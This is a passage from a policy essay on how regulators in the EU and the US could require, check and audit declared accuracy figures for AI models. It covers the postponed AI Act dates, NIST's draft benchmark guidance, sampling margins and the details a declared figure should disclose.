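The accuracy duties apply again if a company builds a high-risk product on a general-purpose model. A supplier who turns Claude into a tool for screening job applicants must declare that tool's accuracy. It seems right to give the supplier this duty, because the supplier knows the tool's purpose and can collect suitable queries. But most people use these models as ordinary chatbots, and someone who asks one about a tax bill or a rash gets no declared figure.

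### Postponed dates and an unfinished standard

Most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Cooley reports that the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, reports that the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

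Companies will look to technical standards to learn what "appropriate" accuracy means. The European Commission has asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards on accuracy and other subjects, according to its *General FAQ*. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes a draft standard, prEN 18229-4, with requirements and guidance on accuracy for AI systems in any sector.

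That draft may be behind its companions. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July overview from Luxembourg, lists the parts on logging, transparency and human oversight among the major European standards in development, but no part on accuracy. It also lists separate drafts on evaluating computer vision and language-processing systems. The cover page of CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that the part on logging went out to national members for comment in May.

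To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft with a positive result at the comment stage could skip the final vote, with any comments held over for the next version. Even if published on time, a standard for all sectors couldn't include a query mix for each one, but it could require every provider to state which mix it used to calculate a declared accuracy figure. That would remove much of the ambiguity.

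### American guidance and tests

The US has no general federal duty of this kind, but NIST offers voluntary guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft called AI 800-2 in January 2026. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running tests, and reporting results. According to ExecutiveGov, it advises testers to report uncertainty, qualify their claims and avoid generalising too far. NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version by early December 2026.

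The draft suggests that testers consider publishing the result for each test question alongside the overall score. This would help outsiders more than a more precise average, because a reader who has those results and can see what each question was about can sort the questions into new categories and apply any weights. With these results, the hypothetical archive that was misled earlier by the broad category "facts" could have separated questions about exchange rates from those about forgotten composers.

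In its comments on the draft, the Princeton University group asked NIST to go beyond average accuracy, citing its finding that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy. It wants testers to repeat each task several times and report the worst outcomes and the severity of failures. It also wants claims to include whether a person will review the model's work. The group argues that an agent with 90% accuracy may be a useful assistant but unsuitable for working alone.

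Civil-rights groups asked for stricter standards in fields such as housing, lending and health care, including results for each legally protected group. The National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organisations made the request in NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). When the alliance tested whether language models steer homebuyers towards different areas by race, its staff read the raw data and found hallucinations and faulty prompt templates that automated scoring had missed.

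In July 2026, NIST also launched its own testing programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, which keeps the test data secret so that developers can't train on it. Organisations can contribute a dataset and a task, and learn how leading models perform on them (NIST, 2026). A hospital or an archive could come close to measuring accuracy on its own mix of queries this way, without building a test system.

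The program is still small. It started with three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and results from a single model. Participation is voluntary. NIST plans to publish each score with its dataset, task, metric and uncertainty, and NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* warns readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks. NIST can't publish the questions without spoiling the test, but it could publish a subject label and a result for each question, which would let readers reweight the scores.

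A separate White House accord, which six AI companies signed in September 2026, is unlikely to change much here. Mascellino describes it in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that the companies have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Those standards could cover how a company measures and advertises accuracy, but neither account mentions this.

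### Which figure suits which task?

Regulators check advertisements, approve products for particular uses and watch for harm after release. The three ways of reporting accuracy help with each of these tasks differently.

| | Usage-weighted figure | Reporting by category | Worst-case figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checking an advertisement | Tests claims about typical use | Tests claims about a subject, language or group | Tests claims such as "at least 95%" or "never" |
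| Approving a specific use | Predicts the total number of errors, if the weights fit that use | Shows which cases need human review | Sets a minimum for every category |
| Watching for harm after release | Tracks the service as a whole | Shows where accuracy has fallen | Helps find new weak spots, with some false alarms |

An advertisement is the easiest of these to audit. The regulator works out which queries a buyer would expect the figure to cover, then buys the product and tests it on them. This works only while the company still offers the version it advertised, so the company should also have to keep its original questions, answers and grades.

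The simplest way to inflate an advertised figure is to choose a mix of queries the model handles well. The invented chat app's company could test only everyday help and truthfully report 98% for model A. A subtler way is to run many tests and publish the best result. Suppose a model is 90% accurate, and its developer tests it on 20 sets of 500 similar questions. By luck alone, the highest of the 20 scores will average about 92.5%. A regulator can prevent this by asking the developer to register the test before running it, or to disclose every test it ran.

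When approving a product, the regulator should start from the queries it will receive. For example, a tool that sorts patients' messages to a hospital might receive 90% routine messages and 10% urgent ones. If it handles 98% of routine messages correctly and 80% of urgent ones, its overall accuracy is 96.2%. It would meet a requirement of 95% overall while mishandling one urgent message in five. A requirement of 95% in each category would prevent its approval.

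A random sample of 1,000 messages would contain only about 100 urgent ones, so the margin of error for urgent messages would be nearly 8 points. Testing 500 urgent and 500 non-urgent messages reduces that margin to 3.5 points. The tester can then weight the results 10% urgent and 90% non-urgent to get an overall figure with a margin of about 1.2 points, the same as with the random sample. Approval tests should include extra queries from the categories where errors matter most.

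An auditor can compare the mix in an approval test with the messages received during a trial period. Without that check, a provider could describe the purpose so narrowly that hard cases fall outside it, or put urgent messages into a broad category such as "clinical". A provider could also tune the product to the test. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026 draft) proposes that organisations design assessments around their own needs. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the draft warns that a model optimised for one benchmark may do no better in real use. Secret questions make such tuning harder, but a provider could still submit many slightly different versions and keep the one that scored best by chance, so the regulator should also limit the number of attempts.

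After release, regulators need to know how many people get wrong answers as well as the error rate. If the rate falls from 2% to 1.5% while use doubles, the number of wrong answers rises by half. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor performance after sale and report serious incidents. The Princeton group also recommends incident reporting for AI, modelled on the anonymous system in US aviation. Incident reports can reveal kinds of failure that no tester thought of, but they can't give an accuracy figure, because many errors go unnoticed.

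A random sample of production traffic gives an error rate, but it requires the most access for the auditor. The auditor should draw the sample, since a company that draws its own can lower the rate by leaving out some queries. Suppose 2% of all answers are wrong, and queries with attached files make up 10% of traffic and have an error rate of 8%. Leaving out those queries lowers the published rate to 1.3%. A company that excludes queries should therefore state how much of its traffic they make up.

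Small categories need their own samples. An auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting that the error rate on questions about medicines has doubled from 1% to 2% needs about 2,300 such questions from before the change and 2,300 from after it. The same grader has to mark both sets. The National Fair Housing Alliance found that this is hard because an AI company can withdraw the model that a tester uses as a grader. The tester can reduce this problem by keeping some expert-graded answers and checking any replacement grader against them before comparing old and new figures.

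### The minimum a declared figure should state

Published scores rarely come with enough information for checks like these. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time.

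Reuel and colleagues propose a common record that links every score to its benchmark, the part of the benchmark used, the scoring metric, the test settings and who reported it. This would make benchmark results much easier to trace. A figure meant to inform the public also needs to include the weight given to each type of query, because even a fully documented benchmark score can come from a mix of queries that nobody has in practice.

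Together, these proposals and the problems in earlier sections suggest five things that any declared accuracy figure should state. Here is how the company behind the invented chat app might do it for model A:

| What to state | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Query source and date | 10,000 text queries drawn at random from the app in March 2026, excluding temporary chats (6% of traffic) |
| Weights | Each query counts equally: 80% everyday help, 18% current facts, 2% rare facts |
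| Scoring rule | An answer is wrong if it contains any false claim or declines to answer; a grader model agreed with experts on 490 of 500 randomly chosen answers |
| Category results | Everyday help 98% (± 0.3), current facts 90% (± 1.4), rare facts 40% (± 6.8), counting sampling error only |
| Who ran the test | The company's own staff; an outside auditor drew the sample and regraded 500 answers |

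The declaration also has to identify the exact model version, tools and effort level. If the company changes any of them, it should either repeat the test or label the figure as applying to the old setup.

An advertisement can't fit all this, but it can fit a sentence such as "95% of answers correct on our users' questions in March 2026, 40% on rare facts." The rest can go on a linked page, much as the FTC's proposed order required of Workado. Naming the weakest category beside the average would warn users who never open the link.

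The outside auditor in the example would help only if competent and independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors that AI companies hire under the White House accord. She runs a company that sells such assessments, so she has an interest in the answer, but the question is fair. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one who grades strictly. Regulators could reduce the pressure to grade leniently by assigning auditors or by regrading a few answers from each audit.

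Developers may object that their query mix is a trade secret, or that publishing the categories where a model performs poorly helps attackers. The share of queries in each broad category reveals little, and OpenAI has already published these shares for ChatGPT. If disclosing a category would be dangerous, such as a kind of request that reliably gets past a safety filter, the company could give the result only to the regulator and state publicly that it has done so.

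A developer that releases a model for anyone to download may never see what people ask it. The developer can still meet all five requirements by using a public benchmark and stating the weighting it used. The hospital or company that uses the model can better measure accuracy on its own queries, so a regulator should ask that organisation for the figure.
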